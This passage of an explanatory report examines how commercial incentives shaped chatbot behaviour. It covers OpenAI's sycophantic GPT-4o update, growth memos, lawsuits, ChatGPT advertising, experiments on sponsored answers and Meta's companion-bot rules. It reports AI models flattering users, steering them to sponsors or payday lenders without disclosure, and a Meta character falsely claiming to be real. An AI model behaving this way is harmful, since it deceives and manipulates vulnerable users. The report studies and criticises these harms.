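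OpenAI later estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07% of its users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. People with psychosis use chatbots too, so these figures don't show that ChatGPT made anyone ill. In an earlier month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, but lonely or distressed people may use ChatGPT more.

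### The protest over GPT-5

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating and challenged delusional thinking. Psychiatrists at Stanford, working with the advocacy group Common Sense Media, compared the two and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems. Platformer said the new models were clearly better at tasks such as coding and creative writing, and seemed to make things up less often.

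Many users were furious. They found GPT-5 colder, and some felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI had removed GPT-4o immediately, but according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*, it reversed the decision within 24 hours after many requests from paying customers. Altman announced that ChatGPT Plus subscribers could keep using the old model. He added that the company would "watch usage" in deciding how long to offer it (quoted in Willison, 2025).

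The protest is good evidence that some people valued GPT-4o highly, but weaker evidence that they wanted it to deceive them. OpenAI (2026) said that paying users had asked for more time to move work such as "creative ideation" to a new model. Others missed GPT-4o's warmth, which a truthful model could also have. Fortune (2026) quotes a user who wrote that every model could say "I love you" but that only GPT-4o made them feel it. That user wanted a relationship, and it is hard to say whether more honest answers would have spoiled it.

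OpenAI finally retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026. Announcing the decision on January 29, the company said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. Fortune estimated this at about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. The true figure was probably higher, because Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe hundreds of millions of users a day. The percentage also understates demand if, as in August, only subscribers could choose the model. Outside developers kept access, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

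OpenAI disappointed some of its most devoted customers when it retired GPT-4o. A company that cared only about retention might have kept the model, but OpenAI was also facing lawsuits over it and had given users of its newer models a choice of personalities, including a "friendly" one.

### The growth memos

In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all OpenAI employees. He wrote that the company faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen, and that the new, safer ChatGPT was not connecting with users. The message linked to a memo that set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. Hill and Valentino-DeVries attribute this account to four employees with access to the company's Slack.

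In a December 1 memo, Altman declared a "code red" and called the moment "a critical time for ChatGPT" (Fortune, 2025). He delayed other projects, including advertising, so that staff could improve the chatbot. He did not say exactly which fixes should come first, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). But he did ask staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", according to the memo as quoted in the Wall Street Journal article *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025).

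Schechner and colleagues interpret this as a call to rely more on users' one-click feedback, the kind of training data that had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. They report that Altman thought the company had dealt with the worst effects and could now benefit from the rest. An unnamed person who had worked on the model told them the approach had produced a "wow" bump in daily active users.

ziyunli's notes on the same article, *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, quote further details from people involved in the training. Millions of times a day, ChatGPT showed users two answers side by side, and OpenAI trained GPT-4o on the answers they preferred. Staff called this LUPO, for "local user preference optimization". Early versions trained heavily on these choices were not much better at science or reasoning in internal tests. Engineers kept using the method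 for later updates because users liked the results, despite warnings from some staff that overusing it could make the model unsafe.

If this is right, the thumbs reward of April 2025 added to an older practice, and at least some staff knew that training on users' preferences raised use without making the model noticeably more capable. An increase in use could still reflect clearer writing or a more pleasant tone, neither of which harms anyone. But Wong's explanation of why OpenAI watches whether users return ("useful enough to come back to") is less convincing if people came back to a model that had hardly improved on those tests.

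Altman's request for "better use" of user signals is ambiguous, because it could also mean giving more weight to long-term satisfaction, as OpenAI had promised in its first post-mortem. The reports do not show how the training changed after either memo. The Decoder relays a claim by The Information, a technology news site, that engagement metrics were taking precedence in the later stages of training. Its example is ChatGPT's habit of ending an answer with several suggestions for what to ask next. Such suggestions would suit a target for daily use, but a helpful assistant might make them anyway.

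There is much stronger evidence that OpenAI had growth targets. The Information's headline *OpenAI’s ChatGPT Nears 1 Billion Weekly Active Users Seven Months After Target* refers to another target, which OpenAI missed.

### The lawsuits

Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025. In response, the company acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. By mid-November there were at least eight such cases in California, according to a motion to coordinate them that is described in The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Five concerned the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. In February 2026 the San Francisco Superior Court ordered twelve cases to proceed together.

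The plaintiffs claim that ChatGPT's "sycophantic design" makes it unreasonably dangerous to vulnerable people. OpenAI has described ChatGPT in its filings as a "software based service". National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) explains that this classification could decide the matter, because product liability law applies to products, not services. The courts may also have to decide whether constitutional free speech protections cover a chatbot's answers.

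Some of the suits are about GPT-4o's original launch in May 2024. According to IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing*, the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety testing into a week to launch a day before Google presented a rival model. Kristie Carrier, whose daughter Alice died in July 2025, is suing the OpenAI Foundation as well as the company and Altman. Another suit, over the student Sam Nelson's accidental overdose, alleges that GPT-4o gave him advice on mixing drugs. Engadget's *Family sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT advice led to accidental overdose* reports that OpenAI responded that the version he had used was no longer available.

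In April 2026, a federal judge allowed a lawsuit by the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself, to proceed. The estate alleges that ChatGPT fed his delusions. OpenAI objected that his mother's estate was already suing in a state court, but the judge held that the two cases were different enough to continue side by side, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The ruling was procedural, and he did not decide whether ChatGPT had caused either death.

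Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on October 14. The eight states mainly accuse the company of making false claims about safety, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The states cite the models' sycophancy and imitation of emotion as evidence that OpenAI was trying to increase engagement and make users dependent. Arizona also argues that OpenAI let commercial priorities displace its public mission. In Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?*, an OpenAI spokesperson replies that no system is perfect and that the company will keep improving protections such as parental controls and reminders to take breaks.

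Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) notes that OpenAI also faced dozens of private suits by then and that no court had established the states' allegations. People were still suing OpenAI over GPT-4o. On October 27, the parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer, alleged that the model had drawn up a schedule for her to reduce her epilepsy medication and discouraged her from telling her doctors. She died the day before OpenAI retired the model, according to Black Enterprise's *OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT Allegedly Coached A User To Stop Seizure Medication* (2026). In December, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) still described the states' claims as allegations.

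The plaintiffs could win without showing that profit made ChatGPT flatter people. The states could win by proving that OpenAI misled the public about safety, whatever its reasons for the model's design. The documents may be more informative than the verdicts. If the plaintiffs obtain the A/B results for HH and the versions it beat, and staff messages about them, outsiders could see how much the return rate mattered.

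### Error, growth target or user demand

OpenAI attributes the update to a failure to measure sycophancy. It had no specific test for sycophancy, its other test results looked good, and it withdrew the model within days of learning how it behaved. If OpenAI had deliberately chosen flattery, it would probably have tried a milder version before giving up, though public ridicule also gave it a commercial reason to withdraw the model.

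But OpenAI had plenty of warning. Its testers noticed the problem, its own rules prohibited it, and Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that training chatbots to keep people coming back carried risks, and that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". OpenAI had been counting its users since early 2023 but two years later still had no pre-launch test for flattery, so the measurement error was partly a result of what the company had chosen to measure.

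The case that a growth target influenced the update relies on Turley's account of how OpenAI began to track use, and on the four employees who said that HH brought people back more often. Together, these accounts suggest that retention was probably one reason OpenAI favoured HH. However, no known document from before the release connects a growth target with the thumbs reward. The October and December memos show what OpenAI wanted later, so they can't explain a decision made in April. They show that, after blaming user feedback for the flattery, OpenAI still set a target for daily users and asked staff to make more use of user signals.

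User demand also contributed. Users gave the thumbs-up ratings, preferred HH in the A/B test and later demanded GPT-4o back. But OpenAI's most vocal users hated HH as soon as it came out. Perhaps they were different people, or perhaps praise that is pleasant in one answer becomes irritating when it appears in all of them. A growth target could still have been a cause, because a company with one has more reason to supply whatever brings people back.

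The public evidence doesn't settle whether HH would have won without the return rate. If users' ratings were enough, a company with no interest in growth could have made the same mistake by trusting what its users said they liked. If HH was ahead mainly because people came back more often, commercial pressure affected the model's behaviour more directly. The evidence does show that OpenAI let favourable responses from users outweigh its own experts' judgement about how the model should behave.

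A nonprofit controlled OpenAI throughout the April 2025 update and its rollback. The company's mission still formally took precedence over profit, even in decisions about a chatbot's tone, but OpenAI was trying to end the nonprofit's control. A week after the rollback began, it announced a revised plan that, according to Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025), left Altman "only partway" to that goal.

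Neither the post-mortems nor Hill and Valentino-DeVries mention the nonprofit's board playing any part in releasing or withdrawing HH. The directors may not have known about the update, because OpenAI had expected it to be "fairly subtle" and did not announce it in advance. Before the release, they could have acted only if someone had told them about the testers' doubts. Afterwards, they would have had little time to intervene, because staff began to withdraw the model after four days.

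## Advertising in ChatGPT

Altman ordered a delay to advertising in his "code red" memo of December 2025, but the delay was short. On January 16, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT, and the first ones appeared in the United States on February 9. Advertising gave the company a way to earn money from the messages of people who never subscribe.

### Who sees the ads, and OpenAI's rules

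OpenAI shows ads to logged-in adults who use the free version of ChatGPT or ChatGPT Go, which costs $8 a month. Plus ($20 a month), Pro ($200 a month) and the business plans have no ads, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT opens ads to 700M users*. The ads may appear below an answer, labelled and visibly separated from it, according to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026).

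OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) explains how the company selects ads. It matches submitted ads with the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and their response to earlier ads. Someone looking for recipes might see an ad for grocery delivery. Advertisers learn how many people viewed or clicked on an ad, but they do not see chats or personal details. OpenAI does not show ads to users who say they are under 18 or who it predicts are under 18, and it keeps ads away from sensitive subjects such as health, mental health and politics. Users can turn off personalisation and delete the data used to choose their ads. Users of the free version can also turn off ads altogether, but they then get fewer messages a day.

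OpenAI's central promise is that "ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you". Under this promise, an advertiser cannot buy a recommendation. But a model that never favoured an advertiser could still prolong conversations so that people saw more ads. In January, OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) addressed this by stating that the company does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. The February post restates the company's principles without that sentence, though OpenAI has not withdrawn it.

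In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI says that in its own products, such as ChatGPT, it will never use system messages to intentionally compromise the model's objectivity. Under the heading "No other objectives", it also says it intends to optimise answers for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that does the user no good.

The first commitment does not cover a travel company that builds its own assistant on an OpenAI model. The second is hard to check because, as OpenAI itself says, it concerns the intent behind training and not only directly measurable behaviour. It also lets OpenAI decide which time on the site is beneficial. Wong's standard is that people come back to what is useful, so almost any return visit would count as beneficial.

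### Revenue and forecasts

OpenAI told investors to expect advertising revenue of $2.5 billion in 2026, $11 billion in 2027, $25 billion in 2028, $53 billion in 2029 and $100 billion in 2030, according to Outlook Business, citing Axios. For 2030, OpenAI assumes 2.75 billion weekly users, so it would have to earn about $36 from each that year.

ChatGPT's advertising business grew quickly. Its annualised revenue, which scales up a recent period to a full year, reached $100 million after about two months, according to The Daily Upside's *OpenAI Touts Early Advertising Win After Buzzkill Cutbacks*. By August 31 it was $1 billion, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, said in December that it had reached $2 billion in November and $3 billion on Cyber Monday, one of the busiest days of the year for online shopping. Because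 the $3 billion scaled up a single day's revenue, she added that she did not "want to oversell it", according to Gupta's *OpenAI’s annualised revenue stalls at $50 billion despite GPT-6.2 launch*. The number of advertisers rose from 20,000 in late August to more than 100,000, and the ads run in 83 countries, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*.

Even $3 billion a year would be only about $2.50 for each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users. To meet the 2030 forecast, OpenAI would have to more than double its audience and earn nearly fifteen times as much from each person. It will probably miss the 2026 forecast, if that forecast referred to money received during the year. Annualised revenue stayed at or below $1 billion until the end of August and $2 billion until November, so the year's total can hardly be much above $1.5 billion.

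It is unclear how well the ads work for advertisers. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) reports that advertising agencies were complaining of poor performance just before OpenAI announced the August milestone. OpenAI replied with examples such as an online shop that made $3 in sales for every $1 spent on ads.

Friar said investors who met her asked most about trust, and next about how OpenAI would make money from its consumers, according to 聯合新聞網's *OpenAI年化營收怎麼算？*. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* reports that investors had grown more worried about the company's finances and that OpenAI planned to show ads more widely.

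On December 3, Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, told staff that "time-discounted revenue" would replace weekly users as the company's main measure (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO*). Time-discounted revenue includes money the company expects in future, but gives it less weight the later it arrives. Brockman called weekly users a "proxy metric" because OpenAI still has to turn use into revenue. According to Mint's *ChatGPT's free tier to stay, but OpenAI to push subscriptions, ads*, he gave the example of a marketing budget that could win either more users in one region or more future revenue in another, and said OpenAI should generally choose the revenue.

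The new target could be better or worse for users than the old one. Only 100 million of the 1.2 billion weekly users pay for a subscription, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI筹备IPO* (2026). A target for weekly users rewards anything that brings the non-paying users back, including flattery. A measure that counts future revenue at least penalises changes that will eventually drive customers away. But Brockman also told staff to plan most projects over about six months, and users may take longer than that to lose trust in a chatbot that has misled them.

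### What an extra message is worth

OpenAI does not publish what a message costs or earns, so the numbers here are invented. If answering a message costs 1 cent in computing, and a chattier tone leads a user to send 100 more messages a month, the extra messages cost OpenAI $1 a month.

If the user has a flat $20 subscription, OpenAI earns nothing from these messages unless they make her more likely to renew. Suppose OpenAI normally makes a $10 profit from her each month. The extra $1 is worth spending only if it raises her chance of renewing next month by about 10 percentage points, or by less if people who renew once tend to stay for several months.

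If she uses the free version and ads earn an average of 1.5 cents a message, the same 100 messages bring in $1.50, which leaves a profit of 50 cents. OpenAI makes this money even if she never comes back. If ads earned only half a cent a message, the extra messages would lose 50 cents, and OpenAI would do better to keep free conversations short. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI's Ads Business Alone Hits $1B Annualized Revenue* cites an estimate by the web analytics firm Similarweb that about 26% of ChatGPT's answers carry an ad. At that rate, each ad would have to earn nearly 6 cents for the average to reach 1.5 cents a message.

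OpenAI seems to have the strongest reason to prolong a conversation when a business pays for each message, but it can lose more from the model's errors than it earns from the extra messages they cause. Suppose a message is priced at 3 cents, 2 cents of which is profit, and a business usually sends 10,000 messages a month, worth $200 in profit. If the business needs 100 more messages because the model got the work wrong, OpenAI gains $2. But if the errors raise the chance of losing the customer next month by more than 1 percentage point, the expected loss is greater than $2.

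| Revenue model | Direct profit from 100 extra messages | What it mainly rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Flat subscription | −$1.00 | Renewal |
| Advertising | +$0.50 | Time spent |
| Metered business access | +$2.00 | Correct work, if the customer checks it |

A subscription business can still profit from flattery, since some of GPT-4o's most devoted users were subscribers. Business customers that cannot judge the quality of a model's work may also pay for a lot of bad work before they notice.

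Under OpenAI's present rules, ChatGPT shows no ads beside a conversation about a user's despair, so a long conversation of that kind costs the company money. A conversation about planning a new kitchen is much more valuable to OpenAI because it can carry ads. Advertising therefore gives the company little direct reason to encourage the kind of conversation described in the lawsuits over GPT-4o. It may give an indirect reason if those conversations get users into the habit of using ChatGPT and they later return to shop.

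### Experiments on sponsored answers

OpenAI has promised not to put sponsorship into ChatGPT's answers, but researchers have tested what could happen if a company did. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated an earlier study on twelve models: ten open models that anyone can download, and two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o.

In each trial, the system prompt made the model a booking assistant for a travel site with three sponsoring airlines. A user asked for help getting to Mumbai. The model could recommend a sponsored flight at $1,200 to $1,500 or an unsponsored one on a similar schedule at $500 to $700. The open models recommended the sponsored flight in 47% of trials on average, with individual models ranging from 17% to 81%. GPT-4o recommended it in 45% and GPT-3.5 Turbo in 61%.

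In a second test, the user had already chosen the cheaper flight and asked the model to book it. GPT-4o brought up the sponsored alternative in 79 of 100 trials. In about 70% of those cases it did not clearly disclose the sponsorship, and in a similar share it described the sponsored flight more favourably than the one the user had chosen.

The most worrying results concerned payday lenders, which offer small, short-term loans at very high cost. The system prompt instructed the models to promote three such lenders, and the user described financial distress. Both OpenAI models mentioned one of the lenders or this type of loan in all 200 of their trials, and the open models did so in 958 of 1,000. Maier and colleagues counted mentions with a keyword search, so a warning against a lender would also count as a promotion. They estimated this error at under 2% after reading 30 replies, but 30 is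 too few to establish such a low rate.

The models apparently did not recommend sponsors in order to increase the travel site's income. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of sponsored recommendations changed by at most 7 percentage points when the site's commission rose from 1% to 20%, but increased by about 80 points when the user's stated wealth rose from $500 to $200,000.

Users who know about the problem can protect themselves. When Maier and colleagues added a request to list every flight in a neutral table and then pick the cheapest acceptable one, sponsored recommendations fell to 1% among the open models and to zero for the two OpenAI models. The paper's title credits the table, but only asking for the cheapest acceptable flight, without discussing sponsorship, reduced the rate to 2.4% among the open models. The instruction about how to choose therefore probably caused most of the drop.

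Maier and colleagues used other AI models to classify the replies, and the exact rates depend on this method. The open models' rate rose from 47% to 71% when a smaller model classified the same text. The two OpenAI models are also old, so the results may not apply to the models ChatGPT uses now.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested the effect on people. The researchers asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of more than 5,000 and told them they would receive it. One in five of the titles shown was randomly designated as sponsored, so the sponsored books were on average no better or worse than the rest. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the others talked to one of five chatbots, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

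| Shopping method | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot with sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

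The detection score is the share of the books a participant identified as promoted that were sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero. Most participants noticed none, and only 22% of those who talked to the openly persuasive chatbot reported any. The labels and warning did not reduce that chatbot's influence by a statistically significant amount.

The chatbots seldom invented facts. They praised the sponsored books in superlatives tailored to the reader's tastes, and described the other books flatly or with caveats. Conversations that disparaged the alternatives were the most likely to end in a sponsored choice, although this is a correlation. A test for false statements alone would have missed most of these distorted comparisons.

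Participants did not seem to feel badly cheated. Those whom a chatbot had persuaded were about as likely as the others to keep their book instead of taking a dollar, and this share fell by only about 5 percentage points after the researchers revealed the sponsorship. But a novel is cheap and most readers can enjoy more than one, while choosing the wrong loan might hurt people far more.

The most relevant comparison for ChatGPT is between the two chatbots that displayed sponsored books first. The one that described the books neutrally sold hardly more sponsored books than the search page did, while the one that argued for them sold more than twice as many. This supports OpenAI's decision to keep ads out of the answers, but it also suggests that advertisers might pay a lot to appear in them. If OpenAI ever allowed that, a "Sponsored" label would probably do little to protect users.

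### Free access, audits and a resignation

Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned as the company began testing ads in ChatGPT and gave her reasons in a New York Times essay in February 2026. She worried that a growing advertising business would give OpenAI strong reasons to override its own rules on ads, though she expected the first ads to follow them and did not consider all advertising wrong. She also thought that ads based on what people had told ChatGPT about their illnesses, relationships and beliefs could manipulate them in ways that nobody yet knew how to prevent.

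No public evidence shows that OpenAI has broken its promise about answers, but there are some signs of the pressure Hitzig predicted. Salvi and colleagues point out that chat advertising had previously been described in the industry as a "last resort". By August, OpenAI was planning new options for businesses to reach people "in more native ways", according to Mint's *OpenAI’s ad business hits $1 billion within 200 days*. Advertisers usually call an ad native when it resembles the material around it. OpenAI may have something harmless in mind, such as letting users ask a shop questions, but the phrase seems at odds with a promise of clear separation. If OpenAI did weaken that promise, the OpenAI Foundation's main remedy would still be to replace the directors.

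OpenAI's main defence is that ads pay for free access. About 1.1 billion people use ChatGPT each week without a subscription, and many of them could not afford one. This is a serious argument, because a poor student who gets a good free tutor gains far more than she loses by seeing an ad for headphones. So far, though, ads can cover only part of the cost of free access. Ad revenue of $3 billion a year is about $2.70 for each free user. If a message cost 1 cent, a figure made up for illustration, that would pay for about five messages a week. Brockman also told staff in his memo that OpenAI would sometimes build new features for paying customers before it could offer them to everyone.

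A second defence is that outsiders can test whether ads affect the answers. An auditor could ask ChatGPT the same shopping questions from accounts with and without ads, or before and after a company starts to advertise, and compare how often it recommends the advertiser. Enough repetitions would expose any large bias towards advertisers.

The same audit would not detect a model that OpenAI had tuned to prolong conversations. If free users and subscribers talk to the same model, comparing the two groups will show no difference. Even ads kept separate from the answers give a company a reason to increase use, which was part of Anthropic's case for keeping ads out of Claude. To test for such tuning, an auditor would need the reward signals and A/B results that OpenAI used to choose between versions.

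OpenAI's own evidence is weak. In March it reported that the ads had "no impact on consumer trust metrics", but it did not say what it had measured. Salvi and colleagues found that most people fail to notice when a chatbot steers them, so trust metrics may not show whether ChatGPT's answers are independent of its ads.

Regulators may obtain better evidence. On August 31 the European Union made ChatGPT the first chatbot subject to the strictest rules of its Digital Services Act. The rules gave OpenAI four months to comply and require it to identify and reduce risks, including harm to users' mental well-being.

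### A duty of loyalty

A fiduciary, such as a trustee, must act in the interests of someone who depends on their judgement. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues that a developer owes this duty to people who use its assistant over a long period. These users come to rely on the assistant but cannot inspect its training, and the developer controls how it behaves. In Lange's view, the developer takes on the duty because it invites this reliance by building a product that appears to act for the user.

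The duty of loyalty forbids the developer to put its own interests above the user's. Lange gives the example of a trustee who invests a trust's money in a venture from which she personally profits. She breaches her duty even if the venture succeeds, because the beneficiary is entitled to judgement free of this conflict.

Training flattery out of a model may improve it, but does not remove the developer's conflict of interest. The developer still profits from engagement and controls the training, so it will make its next decision under the same conflict. OpenAI's conduct in 2025 fits this description, since it set a new target for daily users about six months after withdrawing the flattering update.

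In Lange's view, a feedback signal that tracks real benefit to users creates no conflict of interest. A satisfaction score is an imperfect guide to users' interests, and relying on it becomes disloyal when the developer knows it is misleading but leaves it alone because correcting it would reduce engagement. Shaping the model with a measure tied to retention or revenue creates a conflict from the start.

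A developer should eliminate such a conflict if it can. Otherwise it should keep the conflict from influencing its decisions, and if it can't do that, it should stop the conflicted activity. To protect decisions from the conflict, Lange would separate the teams responsible for engagement and retention from those that decide on training, evaluation and when to intervene in a conversation. Independent reviewers would check the training against users' interests. The company would also record the reasons for decisions that affect users and make clear who was responsible for them.

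OpenAI separates ads from answers on the screen, but Lange wants to separate the people who pursue growth from those who shape the answers. With that separation, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone could have decided whether to release HH in April 2025 without weighing its doubts against the rate at which users came back. A written record would also have shown outsiders why the company released it.

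The proposal has weaknesses. Lange says that commercial assistants are trained to maximise the engagement metric itself. This is nearly true of Meta's AI characters, but the public evidence on ChatGPT shows only that OpenAI trained on users' preferences and considered return visits when it compared versions. Separate teams would also still report to the same chief executive, who wants both growth and a good model. Legal scholars objected to an earlier plan to treat online platforms as fiduciaries, partly because the duty would be hard to enforce on such a scale and might replace stronger regulation. Lange responds by limiting the duty to long-term use of assistants and offering it, alongside regulation, as a guide to how companies should organise themselves. These changes make it easier for a company to adopt the duty and later abandon it.

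OpenAI could try this and keep its advertising and subscriptions, since Lange allows developers to make a profit, but it would have to exempt some of its staff from thinking about revenue. In his December memo, Brockman told all employees to consider a project's effect on revenue before pursuing it, and the press reports mention no exception for those who train ChatGPT.

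## Companion chatbots at Meta, xAI and Character.AI

A companion chatbot plays a character who talks to the user as a friend, confidant or romantic partner. Its maker sells the conversation itself, whereas an ordinary assistant can succeed by ending a conversation quickly. Meta, xAI and Character.AI all offer companion chatbots, and none of them is controlled by a charity or trust. Even Meta's stockholders have little power, because its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, holds most of the votes through a special class of shares.

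People accuse these products of harming users, playing on their feelings to keep them talking, and telling them things that are false. Each accusation needs its own evidence. For example, a character that sulks when a user wants to go to bed may not have said anything false, and a chatbot can give false medical information without playing on the user's feelings.

### Meta's rules for its chatbots

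In August 2025 Reuters revealed an internal Meta document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", which covered both the company's assistant, Meta AI, and the characters on its platforms. Global News carried the Reuters story as *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*. The document ran to more than 200 pages and recorded approval by Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist. Jeff Horwitz, the reporter who obtained it, told Tech Policy Press that Meta wrote it for its own staff and for the contractors who moderate and train its models. It therefore related much more directly to how the models behave than a charter or mission statement does.

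Meta's chatbot rules permitted "romantic or sensual" conversations with children, though they prohibited describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. They also allowed chatbots to give false information. A chatbot could tell someone that advanced colon cancer is typically treated with healing crystals because, according to the rules, "there is no policy requirement for information to be accurate" (Horwitz, 2025, *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York*). But it could not give definitive medical advice with words such as "I recommend".

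The rules allowed false answers but did not require them. According to the document, the answers it allowed were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable", and there is no evidence that Meta rewarded false ones. But a rater who followed these rules and was looking for the more engaging reply would have had no reason to reject a false one.

Horwitz also describes a case in which a false statement probably contributed to a death. Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old from New Jersey, had suffered a stroke and recently become confused. On Facebook Messenger he talked to "Big sis Billie", a character Meta itself had created. The chatbot flirted with him, told him repeatedly that it was real, and gave him an address in New York. In March 2025 he fell while hurrying to catch a train to the city, and died three days later.

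The conversation began with a notice that AI generated the messages and that some might be inaccurate, but the chatbot's first few texts pushed it off the screen. Meta's rules did not prohibit characters from claiming to be real people or proposing to meet. Wongbandue's daughter Julie said that Billie seemed to be giving him what he wanted to hear, "Which is fine, but why did it have to lie?" He had asked several times whether Billie was real, so a truthful answer might well have kept him at home.

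Current and former employees who had worked on the chatbots told Horwitz that the rules reflected Meta's emphasis on boosting engagement. Two of them said that in 2024 Zuckerberg scolded managers for introducing companions too cautiously and complained that safety restrictions had made the chatbots boring. Meta did not comment on this. These sources are anonymous, but Nie and colleagues describe the same goal.

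Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called the passages on children "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", and the company deleted them after Reuters asked about them. Meta kept the provisions that let chatbots give false information or engage in romantic role play with adults.

### Zuckerberg and the New Mexico case

Raúl Torrez, New Mexico's attorney general, sued Meta, accusing it of failing to protect children on Facebook and Instagram. In January 2026 his office filed Meta's internal emails and messages about its chatbots. According to Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026), they show that Mark Zuckerberg approved minors' access to companions that safety staff had warned were capable of sexual interactions.

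Aaj News' *Zuckerberg blocked AI chatbot sex limits for minors, court says* (2026) reports the state's allegations, which no court had ruled on, despite the headline. One employee wrote in February 2024 that Zuckerberg wanted to block explicit conversations with at least the younger teenagers and to stop adults from using characters under 18 for romance. A summary of a meeting that month recorded his view that Meta should be "less restrictive than proposed" and let adults have "racier" conversations. In March, another employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard" for parental controls that could turn the chatbots off, but that the managers in charge of generative AI had refused, citing Zuckerberg's decision.

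Zuckerberg wrote none of the documents cited in the filing. Stone accused the state of "cherry-picking", and his objection had some merit on explicit chats, since the messages show that Zuckerberg favoured some limits. The messages are harder to reconcile with Meta's later claim that its rules had allowed romantic role play with minors by mistake, because in March 2024 staff were working on romance chatbots that under-18s would be allowed to use.

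The messages are good evidence that the chief executive overruled people who wanted stricter limits, but weaker evidence that he did so to increase use. The reason recorded in the meeting summary is "choice and non-censorship". Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global policy, made a commercial argument for stricter limits. He worried that sexual interactions might become teenagers' main use of the companions and asked whether, backlash aside, Meta wanted its products "to be known for" that.

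After a backlash, Meta introduced many of the restrictions it had resisted. In January 2026 it removed teenagers' access to its AI characters until it could build a new version. In July it began alerting parents when their children discussed suicide or self-harm with Meta AI, according to Hutchinson's *Meta AI adds additional safety measures* (2026). Infobae's *Padres y tutores ya pueden ver qué temas consultan sus hijos* (2026) reports that by October, parents who used Meta's supervision tools could see which topics, such as mental health, a teenager had raised with the assistant in the past week. The tools did not show the conversations, so parents could not use them to check whether the assistant's answers were true.

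Torrez won his case. In March 2026 a jury found that Meta had broken New Mexico's consumer protection law 75,000 times and imposed $375 million in penalties. In August Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled that Facebook and Instagram were a public nuisance and ordered Meta to pay another $567 million, mostly to fund treatment for young people. Chatbots were a small part of the case. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) devotes one finding and three short paragraphs to them. Biedscheid remarked that Meta had expressed "exasperated surprise" that teenagers did not use its chatbots as intended, even though it had argued at length that they get around its safety tools.

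The judge ordered Meta to prevent romantic or sexualised conversations between its chatbots and users under 18 in New Mexico, and to stop adults there from simulating such conversations with a minor. He refused to restrict infinite scroll and autoplay, partly because doing so could harm Meta while its competitors kept those features, and partly because the law protects speech and platforms that carry other people's posts. He raised neither objection to the chatbot order. Evelyn Douek of Stanford Law School had told Reuters that letting a user post troubling material is different from producing it, which may be why chatbots are easier to regulate than a feed.

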